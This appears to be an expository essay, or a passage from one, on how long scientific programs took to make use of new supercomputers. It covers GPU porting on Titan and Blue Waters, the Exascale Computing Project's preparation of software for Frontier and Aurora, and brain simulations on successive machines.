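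Manufacturers also had different commands for sending messages until 1993 and 1994, when a group of developers produced a common standard, MPI (Message Passing Interface). Before then, moving a program to another maker's machine could mean rewriting its communication code. Users of the CM-5, a later model of the Connection Machine, had to move when its maker went out of business, and the other machines had different hardware and less sophisticated software.

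For decades, astronomers benefited from processors that doubled in speed about every two years (Fluke, Barnes and colleagues, 2010, *Astrophysical Supercomputing with GPUs*). A program that ran on a single processor became faster without being rewritten. By 2010, the speed of a single processor core had levelled off. Makers were putting more cores on each chip instead, and a program written as one sequence of steps can use only one of them.

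GPUs have far more calculating units than an ordinary processor and much less circuitry for controlling which instructions run next. Before 2007, scientists who wanted to use one had to express their calculations as graphics operations, such as colouring pixels. In June 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for writing GPU programs in an extended version of the C language. CUDA made new programs easier to write, but existing ones still had to be adapted to run on GPUs.

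Users of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used all three designs in under ten years. An early paper on Titan, the laboratory's GPU machine, lists the Cray X1, a vector computer, as the first system of a programme created in 2004. Next came Jaguar, a series of Cray XT machines with ordinary processors, and then Titan. Titan had 18,688 nodes, or separate computers, each with a 16-core processor and a GPU.

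### Amdahl's law

Some parts of a program cannot run in parallel, because each step needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole program. If new hardware speeds up a share p of the original run time by a factor s, the program as a whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the time the unchanged part takes, and p/s is the time the faster part now takes. With s = 20, a program runs 6.9 times as fast if p = 0.9 and 16.8 times as fast if p = 0.99. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes, so the limit is 10 when p = 0.9 and 100 when p = 0.99.

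The part of a program that still runs serially limits its speedup more on larger machines. If code accounting for 99% of a program's original running time is made fully parallel, the program runs only 99 times as fast on 10,000 processors as on one, leaving about 99% of the machine's capacity unused. To use even half the capacity, the parallel code must account for 99.99% of the original running time.

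*Porting Large HPC Applications to GPU Clusters* (Dannert, Marek and Rampp, 2013) describes adapting VERTEX, a Max Planck Society program that simulates exploding stars. One routine, which calculates an interaction between neutrinos and matter, took about half of the run time. It suited a GPU very well because it repeats the same calculation at about 150 million grid points, almost all independent of each other. The GPU ran the routine 54 times as fast as a single processor core, but the whole program became only about twice as fast because the rest of its code still took about as long as before.

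The timings in the paper suggest slightly less than that. On one processor, the routine took 1.96 of the 4.56 seconds that VERTEX needed for each time step, so p was 0.43. With the routine on the GPU, each step took 2.62 seconds, a speed-up of 1.74x. An infinitely fast GPU would have reached 1.75x, so further work on the routine would have gained almost nothing. Dannert and colleagues thought they could achieve a threefold speed-up if they also ported a part that solves linear equations, but the library routines it needed did not yet run on the GPU.

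Reported speed-ups also depend heavily on the comparison. The GPU was 54 times as fast as one processor core, but only seven times as fast as all eight. Most of the astronomy papers that Fluke and colleagues cite reported gains of 10 to 100 times over a single core. A tenfold gain over one core is only a 1.25-fold gain over a program that fully uses eight.

Researchers can partly avoid Amdahl's limit by running a larger problem instead of running the same one faster. VERTEX took 4.56 seconds per step on one processor and 4.63 seconds on 128 processors with 128 times as much total work. A bigger machine therefore allowed more detailed simulations, but it could not shorten a given simulation much.

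### Slow memory and data movement

Even the parts of a program that do run in parallel may spend most of their time waiting for data. According to the National Research Council, the arithmetic speed of common microprocessors rose by 59% a year from 1988 to 2004, or about a thousandfold. The rate at which they could read from memory rose by 38% a year between 1982 and 2004, but by only 23% a year after 1995. The delay before requested data arrives improved by 5.5% a year, or a factor of about 2.4 over the sixteen years from 1988. One arithmetic operation took six times as long as this delay in 1988, but by 2004 a processor could do more than 100 operations while it waited.

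Chip designers shortened the wait for data with caches, small fast memories on the chip that hold recently used data. A cache helps a program that reuses the same numbers or reads neighbouring ones. It helps much less when a program jumps around in memory, because the chip fetches data in blocks. If the program needs only one number from a block of sixteen, 15/16 of the traffic is useless. Vector machines handled such programs better, and the Council reported that machines with very good access to memory could run some programs up to 30 times as fast as clusters of ordinary processors. Moving one of these programs to a newer, nominally faster cluster could slow it down.

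GPUs have their own fast memory. Some nodes of Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, each combined a processor with a GPU. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2017) gives the speed at which the GPU could read its memory as 250 gigabytes a second, nearly five times the processor's 51. But the GPU's memory held only 6 gigabytes, against the processor's 32, and data had to reach it over a much slower link. Dannert and colleagues measured this kind of link at 5.7 gigabytes a second with the same model of GPU.

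The time spent moving data between the processor and the GPU made a port of GENE, a program that simulates turbulence in fusion plasmas, almost useless. The researchers moved one calculation, which had taken about 40% of the run time, to the GPU. For every slice of results, the program had to send five slices of data to the GPU and bring one back. The calculation took 4.1 seconds with one processor and one GPU, compared with 4.4 on the processor alone. With two processors and two GPUs, it took 2.3 seconds, compared with 2.1 on the two processors alone. When the researchers left out the transfers, it took as little as 3.0 seconds on a single GPU.

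One remedy was to wait for the next generation of the link, which would be almost twice as fast. The other was to move more of GENE onto the GPU, so that the GPU could do more work on the same data. For a program like GENE, porting the most time-consuming part may therefore bring almost no benefit until programmers have also ported much of the surrounding code. So a port is riskier than the several person-months that Dannert and colleagues spent on each program suggest.

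### Checking that the results still hold

A ported program may give slightly different answers from the original. Computers round the result of every floating-point operation, so the order of additions can change a total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, which changes the order of the additions. Researchers then have to work out whether a difference in output comes from harmless rounding or from a mistake in the new program.

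Early GPUs made the checking harder because they were designed for graphics, which seldom needs more than 32-bit numbers. Fluke and colleagues noted that one of Nvidia's models ran 64-bit calculations at an eighth of its 32-bit speed, although the next generation ran them at half. Some programmers used pairs of 32-bit numbers in place of 64-bit ones. Interference such as a cosmic ray can change a stored number, so long calculations also needed error-correcting memory, which not every GPU had.

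New algorithms need even more checking. The National Research Council thought users were often right to be wary of replacing a method they knew and trusted, even if it was not the best. But an algorithm for a GPU can be simpler than the one it replaces. Fluke and colleagues give the example of gravitational microlensing, in which the stars of one galaxy bend the light of an object behind it. The standard program treated groups of stars as single objects, because adding up the effect of every star would have taken months or years on the processors of the early 1990s. A GPU program that added up every star's effect took weeks to write, while a good version of the standard method would have taken several months. The GPU program was also more accurate and ran at least as fast as the standard one did on a single core.

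Fluke and colleagues advised astronomers to find out why an old program was complicated before porting it. This helps only where the complications were added to save arithmetic and the simple method splits easily into parallel pieces. It is of little help for climate models, whose complexity comes mostly from the climate itself.

### Scarce programmers and long-lived programs

Few people had the skills for this work. According to a survey that the National Research Council used, American and Canadian computer science departments awarded 849 doctorates in 2002. Of the 678 graduates with a known specialty, 35 had specialised in scientific computing, fewer than in any other area, while 147 had chosen AI and robotics. Universities often did not give tenure to people who mainly wrote programs, and people with these skills could earn more at Google or on Wall Street. The survey leaves out physicists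 and engineers who learned to program supercomputers during their doctorates, so the supply was larger than these figures suggest. Research groups still told the National Research Council that there were too few of the "hero programmers" they relied on.

The shortage of scientists trained in parallel programming continued when GPUs arrived. Fluke and colleagues wrote that the average astronomer had no such training. In the 2013 outreach survey of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 61% of respondents asked for training in GPU programming, more than for any other topic.

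Better programming tools might have made up for some of the missing expertise. Dannert and colleagues saw the need to write special GPU routines as the largest obstacle to wider use, and hoped for tools that would let a programmer mark a loop and leave the rest to the compiler. Experience with Titan suggests that such tools save less work than hoped. In a presentation on the lessons of the Oak Ridge ports, Wells (2015) estimated that developers spent 70 to 80% of their time restructuring programs, whichever GPU language they chose. By that estimate, a tool that eliminated all the other work would have cut the total by at most 30%.

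According to Wells, programs reorganised for GPUs often ran much faster even without one. Denovo, which simulates radiation, ran twice as fast, and CAM-SE, a model of the atmosphere, ran more than 1.7 times as fast. Part of the improvement that research groups credited to GPUs may therefore have come from reorganising old code, which they could have done years earlier.

Programs also last much longer than the machines they run on. The National Research Council found that developers used and extended most supercomputer programs over decades, and that many had hundreds of thousands of lines. Fortran 77 was still in heavy use 27 years after it became a standard. Jaguar's XT5 version ran users' programs for three years and four months, from August 2008 to December 2011 (Abston, Adamson and colleagues, 2018, *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2017*). Oak Ridge put Titan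 into full service on 31 May 2013. Rogers (2013) expected it to last five years, and it lasted just over six. A program in use for twenty years would outlast three to six such machines.

Because of this difference in lifetimes, developers hesitated to port a program even when, as the Council reported, they could expect to more than double its speed. The next machine might need a different port. CUDA added to the risk because its programs ran only on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia could change it at any time. Fluke and colleagues recommended OpenCL, an open standard that worked on several makers' chips. However, on one of their two Nvidia systems, the CUDA version of a test program was 40 to 55% faster. Most astronomers chose CUDA. In June 2010, 51 abstracts in the main astronomy database mentioned CUDA and four mentioned OpenCL.

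Scientists also kept changing their programs while others were porting them. Wells called such a program a "moving target", because a team has to add each new feature to the GPU version as well. Dannert and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing parts of GENE and VERTEX whose algorithms were no longer changing much.

### When porting is worth the time

Fluke and colleagues proposed that astronomers decide by comparing the total time to a scientific result, which they called the time to science:

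T(science) = T(learn) + T(implement) + T(run) + T(analysis)

A GPU shortens only a program's running time. Learning to use it and implementing the program take longer than on an ordinary processor, and analysis takes about the same time.

Suppose a group needs 12 months to learn GPU programming and port its program, does no other computing in that time, and then gets a 4x speed-up. If it had 24 months of computing left at the old speed, porting cuts the total to 12 + 24/4 = 18 months. If it had only 6 months left, porting raises the total to 12 + 6/4 = 13.5 months, so the group would finish sooner with its existing program.

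More generally, if porting takes P months, the speed-up is S and the group has R months of computing left, porting saves time when P + R/S is less than R, or

R > P × S / (S − 1)

For P = 12, the group must have more than 16 months of computing left if the speed-up is 4x, and more than 24 months if it is 2x. No speed-up helps a group with less than 12 months left. If the "several person-months" that Dannert and colleagues spent on VERTEX meant six months of one person's time, its 1.74x speed-up would save time overall only after about 14 months of computing.

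The life of the machine limits how long a port can usefully take. A group that started porting on the day Jaguar's XT5 version opened would have had 40 months before it closed. With a 2x speed-up, the port would have had to take less than 20 months to produce any extra science before the machine closed. The group would do better if the next machine could also run the ported program.

Few groups could stop their research in any case. The National Research Council pointed out that researchers had papers and doctoral theses to finish, or results to deliver by a fixed date. A group can keep working if somebody else does the porting. In the example with 24 months of computing left, the group would complete 12 months' worth with the old program during the port and the remaining 12 in three months with the new one, finishing after 15 months instead of 18. Oak Ridge assigned its own specialists to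 work with users in this way, which avoided much of the delay but required paying the specialists' salaries.

The test assumes a fixed amount of work, so it leaves out questions that only a faster program could answer. Dannert and colleagues doubted that a twofold or threefold speed-up made many such questions answerable, and gave this as a reason why some scientists would not invest in porting. A two-dimensional VERTEX simulation took a few months on 256 cores, while the latest three-dimensional ones used up to 64,000 cores, 250 times as many. Doubling the speed of each node therefore did not bring a group much closer to running three-dimensional simulations.

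### Early adopters

Some research moved to GPUs quickly because its calculations suited the hardware. Astronomers were using GPUs in 2007, before CUDA existed, to calculate the gravitational pull of stars on each other. For 10,000 stars, the GPU receives 10,000 positions and calculates about 100 million pulls, so each position sent over the slow link to the GPU is used in thousands of calculations. The GPU can also calculate the force on each star separately.

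Molecular dynamics programs simulate how atoms move in proteins and other molecules, largely through similar calculations. Two of them, NAMD and AMBER, accounted for most use of the GPU nodes on Blue Waters between April 2013 and September 2016. AMBER did most of its work on the GPU and used only one processor core per node, so it probably avoided much of the traffic that had held back GENE.

Many chemists and biologists also share these two programs, so porting each one once served all its users. The National Research Council had already suggested in 2005 that shared programs would be easier to move between machines, because large teams write them in separate modules and can replace a few modules without changing the rest. A small group with its own program had to do the same porting work for far fewer users.

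Lattice physicists, who calculate the behaviour of quarks on a four-dimensional grid, also used the GPUs of Blue Waters, mostly through a program called CHROMA. Their calculations repeat the same small operation at every grid point, and their speed depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the GPU's fast memory helped greatly as long as the data stayed there. Neural networks suited GPUs for similar reasons, since training them is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers.

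### GPU use on Titan and Blue Waters

Records from Blue Waters show that researchers can keep GPU nodes occupied without using the GPUs well. Of its 26,864 compute nodes, 4,228 had a GPU, and these provided 47% of the machine's peak speed. Jones and colleagues found that the GPU nodes were about as heavily booked as the ordinary nodes, but in jobs that used GPUs, the GPUs were busy only about 55% of the time. The figure was over 90% for the program MELD and under 30% for NAMD, one of the two programs that used the GPU nodes most.

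Every node on Titan had a GPU, but researchers could choose whether to use it. A program that ran only on the CPUs could use little more than a tenth of a node's peak speed, judging by the almost identical nodes of Blue Waters. Adapting a program well for GPUs could recover almost all of the rest. WL-LSMS, a program that simulates magnetic materials, ran nine times as fast with GPUs as without them on 18,561 nodes, according to the presentation *Measuring GPU Usage on Cray XK7 using NVIDIA's NVML and Cray's RUR*.

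How many researchers used the GPUs depends on whether use is measured in hours or jobs. The figures below for hours come from Abston and colleagues. Those for jobs come from *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, by Wang, Oral and colleagues, which analysed the record of every job from April 2015 to July 2019.

| What is counted on Titan | Share that used GPUs |
|---|---|
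| All jobs, average for 2015 to 2019 | about 20% |
| All jobs, 2018 (the highest year) | 28% |
| Jobs on 10,000 or more nodes, 2015 | 59% |
| Jobs on 10,000 or more nodes, 2017 | 78% |
| Computing hours, 2017 | 60% |
| Hours of small and exploratory projects, 2017 | 29% |

Most jobs on Titan were tiny, and 60% of them used a single node, often for development and testing. The share of hours is therefore a better measure of how much research used the GPUs than the share of jobs, which never reached half. The GPU share of hours was 3.5% higher in 2017 than in 2016, which puts the 2016 share at 57 or 58%. If wide use means half of all hours, Titan reached it by the end of 2016, about three and a half years after entering full service. It may have done so sooner, since most of the largest jobs already used GPUs in 2015.

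Selection explains some of the high share of hours spent on programs that used GPUs. Reviewers for INCITE, the largest of the three programmes that allocated time on Titan, considered how applicants planned to use the GPUs, so groups with unported programs were less likely to get time. Selection cannot explain all of it, because a second programme, ALCC, had no such requirement, and its projects spent 72% of their hours on programs that used GPUs, compared with 62% for INCITE. The share was low among exploratory projects partly because many of them came to Titan to begin porting.

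The 60% also overstates how much the GPUs were used, because it includes all the hours of any program that used them. If Titan's GPUs were busy for 55% of those hours, as on Blue Waters, they were busy for only about a third of the computing time in 2017.

Hardware failures also delayed the use of Titan's GPUs. From 2015, a manufacturing defect caused the GPUs to fail unusually often, and jobs on thousands of nodes were the most likely to include a faulty one. Wang and colleagues found that users responded by submitting smaller jobs. Among jobs on 10,000 or more nodes, the share that used GPUs fell to 42% in 2016. Oak Ridge had replaced 11,000 of the GPUs by March 2018. The largest jobs used GPUs most in 2017 and 2018, when Titan was four to five years old and its successor, Summit, was almost ready.

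Oak Ridge had also started early. The Register's *Oak Ridge lab* (2012) reported that by October 2012 the laboratory had been porting programs with Cray and Nvidia for 18 months so that it could "do science on day one". Some teams came close. In 2014, Titan's first full year of service, one group used the GPUs for what was then the largest simulation of the structure of the universe, according to Wells. But the wide-use lag excludes the two years between the start of porting, around April 2011, and Titan's entry into full service. If those years are included, GPU programs may have taken more than five years to account for half of Titan's hours.

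## Preparing software before the machine arrives: exascale computing, 2016 to 2026

Oak Ridge began porting programs two years before its GPU machine Titan entered full service, and GPU programs still took up to three and a half more years to use half of the machine's hours. The US Department of Energy allowed much more time for the first exaflop/s machines. In 2016, years before any such machine existed, it set up the Exascale Computing Project, which paid scientists to rewrite their programs.

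### A $1.8 billion software project

The Exascale Computing Project cost $1.8 billion and employed about 1,000 people at 15 government laboratories and dozens of universities and companies, according to its director, Diachin (2023), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project Update for the September ASCAC Meeting*. Teams of scientists prepared 25 applications, each a program set up to answer a particular scientific question. Other teams worked on about 70 shared software products, such as libraries of mathematical routines. The project also paid for research at six chip and computer makers, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Those contracts cost the government over $280 million, according to a former director, Kothe (2025), in *Exascale Computing Project History and Lessons Learned*.

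The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its next machine, Cori, due in 2016, had Intel processors with over 60 cores each, and most existing programs did not split their work finely enough to keep so many cores busy. NERSC planned to help adapt 20 programs to Cori. Berkeley Lab, which houses the centre, announced that it was hiring eight postdoctoral researchers to work with the programs' developers. NERSC also arranged early test hardware and sessions with engineers from Cray and Intel. Most of the centre's other users had to rely on general training. NERSC's later machine, Perlmutter, used GPUs, which required further changes to programs.

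The Exascale Computing Project also relied on test machines. In May 2019 Oak Ridge announced the contract for Frontier, which would use AMD's GPUs. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (Bauman, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by staff who prepared programs for Frontier, describes three generations of test machines. The first arrived in 2019 with much older AMD GPUs, and the second in 2020. The third, Crusher, opened to selected teams in January 2022 with 192 nodes identical to Frontier's. Teams could give each GPU the same amount of work it would have on Frontier, and AMD could fix its compilers and tune its libraries before the full machine opened. Only teams that had signed non-disclosure agreements could use these machines.

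### The figure of merit

The project needed a way to measure improvement that did not reward a program for doing needless arithmetic. For 11 of the applications, it used a figure of merit, which is the rate at which a program does scientific work on a set problem. A climate model's rate, for example, could be the number of years it simulates per day of computing. Siegel, Draeger and colleagues (2022), in *Application Results on Early Exascale Hardware*, give the formula for the improvement in a particle physics program, which in simpler symbols is

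F = (t1 × f1) / (t2 × f2)

Here t1 is the time the problem takes on the old machine and f1 is the fraction of that machine it uses, while t2 and f2 are the same quantities for the new machine. If a calculation takes 100 hours on all of the old machine and 4 hours on half of the new one, F is 100 / (4 × 0.5), or 50. Because F includes the fractions, it counts the work that several copies of the program would do if they filled the machine. A team could therefore meet its target without ever running one calculation on most of an exascale machine, although the definition of first use requires such a run.

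The baseline was each application's performance on one of the fastest machines available when the project began, such as Titan or Cori, which ran at 10 to 20 petaflop/s. An exaflop/s is 50 times 20 petaflop/s, so the project set a target of a 50-fold improvement. The criterion for success was that 6 of the 11 applications reach it.

The improvement could come from a better algorithm as well as from the hardware, provided the results were at least as accurate. For the climate model E3SM, a conventional approach that resolved clouds in 1 km boxes for long enough to be useful would have needed 5,000 times as much computing. The team instead calculated the cloud processes in 1 km boxes and the rest of the model in 25 km boxes. The model's speed rose from 0.011 to 5 simulated years a day, about 450-fold, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *ECP Application Development Summaries* (2024).

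The remaining 14 applications were too new, or changed too much, to have a baseline. Each had to show that it could run a specified problem on an exascale machine. It had to use the accelerators, scale to the full machine and include all the necessary physics, but it did not have to run the problem at full size. Four of these applications came from the nuclear weapons laboratories and went through a separate review.

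| Group | Needed for success | Runs finished by September 2023, some still under review | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 applications with a figure of merit | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 science and energy applications with a set problem | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 nuclear weapons applications with a set problem | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Of the project's 21 applications outside the weapons laboratories, 19 succeeded, according to Kothe. This was better than the project's leaders had expected in late 2021, when they rated 15 as near certain or very likely to succeed and one as a toss-up.

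Most of the applications with a figure of merit far exceeded their target. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) reports nine improvements, ranging from 70 to 3,467 times, with a median of 334. Frontier's Linpack speed of 1.19 exaflop/s was 60 to 120 times that of the baseline machines. The median improvement was therefore three to six times what faster hardware alone would explain.

Part of that extra improvement came from programs that were poorly optimised at the start. Andrew Siegel, who led the project's work on applications, acknowledged in his part of Diachin's 2023 presentation that the measure could penalise programs that developers had optimised before the project began. A 50-fold improvement also did not always require an exascale machine. On Frontier, the cosmology program HACC reached about 230 times its baseline, but only 4.2 times its performance on Summit, Oak Ridge's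 previous machine. HACC had therefore already improved about 55-fold on Summit, which was well short of an exaflop/s.

### How two programs changed

Pele simulates fuel burning in engines. It divides space into cells, with smaller cells where more detail is needed, and calculates the gas flow and chemical reactions in each. When the project began, Pele was written in a mixture of C++ and Fortran for machines like Cori, which had many processor cores but no GPUs.

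The team built two trial versions for GPUs. One used OpenACC, which lets programmers mark loops for a compiler to send to the GPU. The other used C++ and AMReX, a library shared by several of the project's teams that handles the differences between GPUs from different makers. The two versions ran equally fast. The team chose C++ and abandoned its Fortran code because Fortran compilers for GPUs were poor and a single C++ version could run on ordinary processors as well as GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The C++ version was also twice as fast as the Fortran code on ordinary processors, so here too some of the benefit came from reorganising old code.

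Chemistry takes up most of Pele's running time. The old version solved the reactions one cell at a time, while the new one solves all the cells in a block as one large system of equations, which suits a GPU much better. The programmers also rewrote the reaction calculations so that each thread stored fewer numbers. On thousands of nodes, the largest gain came in March 2021, when AMReX began exchanging the values at the edges of neighbouring blocks while other calculations continued.

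The team used a feature that moves data automatically between the memories of the processor and the GPU, so they could port Pele one section at a time and keep the program working throughout. They later had to remove the feature to get good speed from Frontier's AMD GPUs. By March 2023, Pele ran 75 times as fast on one node as it had in 2018, according to Bauman and colleagues. The move from Summit to Frontier made it 4.2 times as fast, so most of the gain came earlier, from the rewriting and the first move to GPUs.

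LSMS, which calculates how electrons behave in solids, needed much less work. It is the core of WL-LSMS, which had run well on Titan's GPUs, so it already had GPU code written in CUDA. Most of its running time goes to multiplying large matrices and solving equations with them. For Frontier, the team replaced LSMS's own method for part of this work with standard routines from AMD's library, which did slightly more arithmetic but ran faster.

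The team then converted the remaining GPU code to HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Tests showed that working out where each number was stored interfered with the main calculation, so the programmers rearranged those steps. On an iron-platinum test problem, LSMS ran 7.5 times as fast on one of Frontier's GPUs as on one of Summit's. Frontier has four GPUs per node and Summit has six, so the gain per node was about fivefold.

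LSMS benefited from the similarity between HIP and CUDA. AMD provided a tool that converted most CUDA code automatically. When Oak Ridge used it on a set of test programs, the converted versions ran at 99.8% of the original speed on Summit. Bauman and colleagues found that programs that already had GPU code moved to Frontier most successfully. Frontier's quick start was therefore partly due to the earlier work on Titan and Summit.

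Even a program with GPU code could fail. LAMMPS simulates the motion of atoms, and one of its models crashed at unpredictable points on AMD's GPUs. Small changes to the code or to the timing of a run could change where the fault appeared. The developers and AMD's compiler engineers eventually traced it to how the compiler handled data that did not fit in the GPU's fastest storage. Few research groups could have found such a fault without the manufacturer's help.

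### Late machines

Frontier took first place on the TOP500 in May 2022, but the full machine opened to all the project's teams only in April 2023. In September 2023 large jobs still had stability problems, and teams saved intermediate results so they could restart after a failure. Faulty compilers also held up two applications. The astrophysics application ExaStar was stuck because of a fault in a Fortran compiler, and the project rated the materials program QMCPACK as unlikely to meet its target because of faults in another compiler.

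Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora, which uses Intel GPUs, was later still. Engineers finished installing it in June 2023, and the project's teams got access to the full machine in November, a month before most of their technical work was due to end. By May 2024 these teams had used 411,000 node-hours on Aurora (one node-hour is one node running for one hour), compared with 10.1 million on Frontier by the end of 2023. The 16 science and energy applications that had met their targets by then had all done so on Frontier. Two of them, EXAALT and ExaSky, had also run their set problems on Aurora.

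ALCF, the Argonne centre that operates Aurora, completed acceptance testing in December 2024 and planned to put the machine into service in January 2025, 19 months after installation and about a year after the project's technical work had ended. Porting was not the main cause of this delay, since 13 teams had their programs fully running on Aurora by May 2024.

The project extended its schedule twice, by three months each time, because its teams got access to the exascale machines later than planned. Diachin partly blames Covid-19 for the late access and puts the cost of the extensions at $32.6 million and $25.4 million, or $58 million in total. When the hardware is late, a project that prepares software in advance has to keep paying its programmers or risk losing them before the machine opens.

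The nuclear weapons laboratories' own exascale machine, El Capitan, would not be ready before the project ended, so they judged their four applications through existing internal reviews. Three had passed by February 2024, nine months before El Capitan became operational. The laboratories planned only a brief period of open science before moving the machine to classified work, so outsiders can learn little about how well the applications now use it.

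Europe also gave researchers early access to hardware for JUPITER, its exascale machine at the Jülich research centre in Germany. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026), by developers of brain simulation software, used JEDI, a smaller machine, through JUPITER's early access programme. One of the first results from JUPITER itself was CytoNet, an AI model that analyses images of brain tissue. Researchers trained it in under five days on 4,096 of the machine's processors, using 6.5 petabytes of images from 21 brains, according to NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*. Nvidia makes those processors, so it has an interest in reporting successes. Training a neural network suits GPUs well, so CytoNet does not show how quickly older simulation programs can move to JUPITER.

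### How much of the lag disappeared

The first-use lag on Frontier was no more than seven months, measured from the machine's appearance on the TOP500. In 2022 COAST, a program that searches medical literature for unknown connections, ran on Frontier at 1.004 exaflop/s and became a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize. WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, won the prize that year with work on Frontier and three other machines. Both results came before the full machine opened to all the project's teams in April 2023, so there was no first-use lag if it is measured from that date.

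By late September 2023, 15 of the 21 prepared science and energy applications had finished their target runs, so the median application finished less than six months after the machine opened, or 16 months after its TOP500 listing. But these were single demonstrations, whereas the figures for Titan cover everyday computing, so comparing them does not show how much faster wide use became.

The project's teams needed little of Frontier's time. By the end of 2023 they had used 10.1 million node-hours, equal to about 46 days on 9,074 nodes, the number one program used in a run on nearly the whole machine. A successful demonstration also does not guarantee useful science. The project's leaders wrote in *The Scientific Impact of the Exascale Computing Project* that its success would ultimately depend on the scientific and engineering advances it enabled.

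Most of the delay had moved to the years before the machine opened. A team that started in 2016 and finished its target run in 2023 had worked for seven years. For Titan, it took less time, about five years, from the start of porting until GPU programs used half of the machine's hours. The exascale teams could use their improved programs on Summit and Perlmutter in the meantime, so they did not spend all seven years waiting. Early preparation also benefited the owner of an exascale machine, because the machine could do useful work for more of its short life.

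Preparing so far ahead also tied the project to the priorities of 2016. Kothe estimates that it spent less than 5% of its money on AI, even though AI advanced rapidly during the project's later years. Persuading its sponsors to start any formal AI work took six months, and people treated the 2016 statement of the project's purpose as "set in stone". He calls the small role of AI a missed opportunity but did not think the project should have cut its other work to make room.

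### Programs outside the project

The project chose its 25 applications from 150 proposals. Researchers from the Department of Energy's laboratories led all 25, and university and company researchers could join only as team members. Kothe describes the result as "haves and have nots", with one application per field. The $1.8 billion averages about $72 million per application, though much of it paid for shared software and hardware research. Few groups outside the project could have spent close to that much.

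How the other 125 proposals fared is unclear, and the best evidence is indirect. Bauman and colleagues concluded that programs do not become ready for such machines without deliberate support. The eight measured speed-ups they report between Summit and Frontier, ranging from 4.2 to 7.5 times, came from teams that had early hardware, specialist help and previous GPU experience. A typical research group would probably have gained less, or taken longer to gain as much.

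Organizations outside the project benefited from its shared software. NASA and the US weather agency NOAA worked with the project on using its tools, and the fusion company TAE Technologies adopted several of its programs and moved from ordinary processors on one machine to GPUs on another. Some of the selected programs also have many users. GAMESS, a chemistry program, has 150,000 in more than 100 countries. Some improvements to LAMMPS, another selected program, made it over 50% faster on several makers' GPUs. The project therefore reached far more scientists than its list of 25 applications suggests, but mainly those who could use the same programs and libraries.

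The project ended without a formal successor, although an advisory committee had recommended in 2020 a shared programme to maintain the software. According to Diachin, the application teams turned to government science and energy offices, the weapons programme and the laboratories' own research budgets for funding. By May 2024, about half of the teams had at least 50% of their former funding, usually for somewhat different work, and many of their members had dispersed. The Department of Energy also funds a consortium to maintain the shared libraries and tools. If the next generation of machines needs another large rewrite, many teams will have fewer people to do it.

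### Brain simulations on successive machines

Large brain simulations show how the lag varied within one field. The main cases for which both dates are known are these:

| Machine | In service or first listed | Simulation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, Japan | opened to researchers in September 2012 | 1.73 billion neurons, August 2013 | 11 months |
| Fugaku, Japan | first place on the TOP500 in 2020 | nearly 10 million detailed neurons, November 2025 | about 5 years |
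| LineShine, China | listed in June 2026 | 100 trillion synapses, September 2026 | about 3 months |

The K computer's opening date comes from *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* (2014). RIKEN (2013), the institute that ran the machine, reported that the simulation used 82,944 processors and connected its neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. The K computer had 705,024 cores (Dice Insights, 2013), with eight cores per processor, so the simulation used 94% of the machine's processors and counts as first use. Simulating one second of brain activity took 40 minutes.

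The researchers used NEST, an existing open-source program, but had to develop new ways of storing the network's data. The program was ready within a year. The simulation used nearly all of one of the world's fastest machines, but OIST, an institute in Okinawa that took part, reported that it exceeded the previous record by only 6% in neurons and 16% in synapses.

The Fugaku team used the extra computing power for detail instead of size. Fugaku is about 40 times as fast as the K computer on Linpack, but the team's simulation had less than a hundredth as many neurons as the one on K. It modelled the whole cortex of a mouse, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, GeekWire reported. The simulation followed voltages and flows of charged atoms through many separate sections of each neuron, according to the Allen Institute, which took part.

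The five-year interval for Fugaku is therefore a poor measure of porting time. The simulation depended on the institute's databases of cell types and connections, and on a neuron simulator called Neulite, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). If either the data or the simulator was not ready in 2020, the simulation could not have run then. The delay before a field first uses a machine can include years of waiting for things unrelated to the machine.

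The delay on JUPITER has not yet ended. Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer simulation, also leads a project to simulate a network the size of the human cortex, which has about 20 billion neurons. His team has shown that a network of that size can scale to JUPITER, but Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes the full simulation as a plan. JUPITER relies on GPUs, so the software has to both build and run its networks on them. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) addresses the building step.

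The shortest interval, three months, is for LineShine. It is counted from the machine's TOP500 listing, so the true interval may be longer. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator for LineShine at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, roughly the number in a human brain and about ten times as many as were simulated on the K computer. LineShine, like the K computer and Fugaku, has no accelerators, so the developers did not have to adapt their software for GPUs.

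## How neural networks came to use the newest chips, 2004 to 2024

Neural network researchers had no equivalent of the Exascale Computing Project when GPUs became programmable. Small groups adapted their own programs to cards made for video games. One of the earliest attempts was in 2004, eight years before the 2012 contest result that persuaded much of the field to switch. AI companies now start using new chips much sooner, partly because nearly all of their work consists of one kind of calculation.

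### Neural networks on gaming cards

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights. A computer runs a whole layer on many inputs at once by multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, one holding the weights and the other the inputs.

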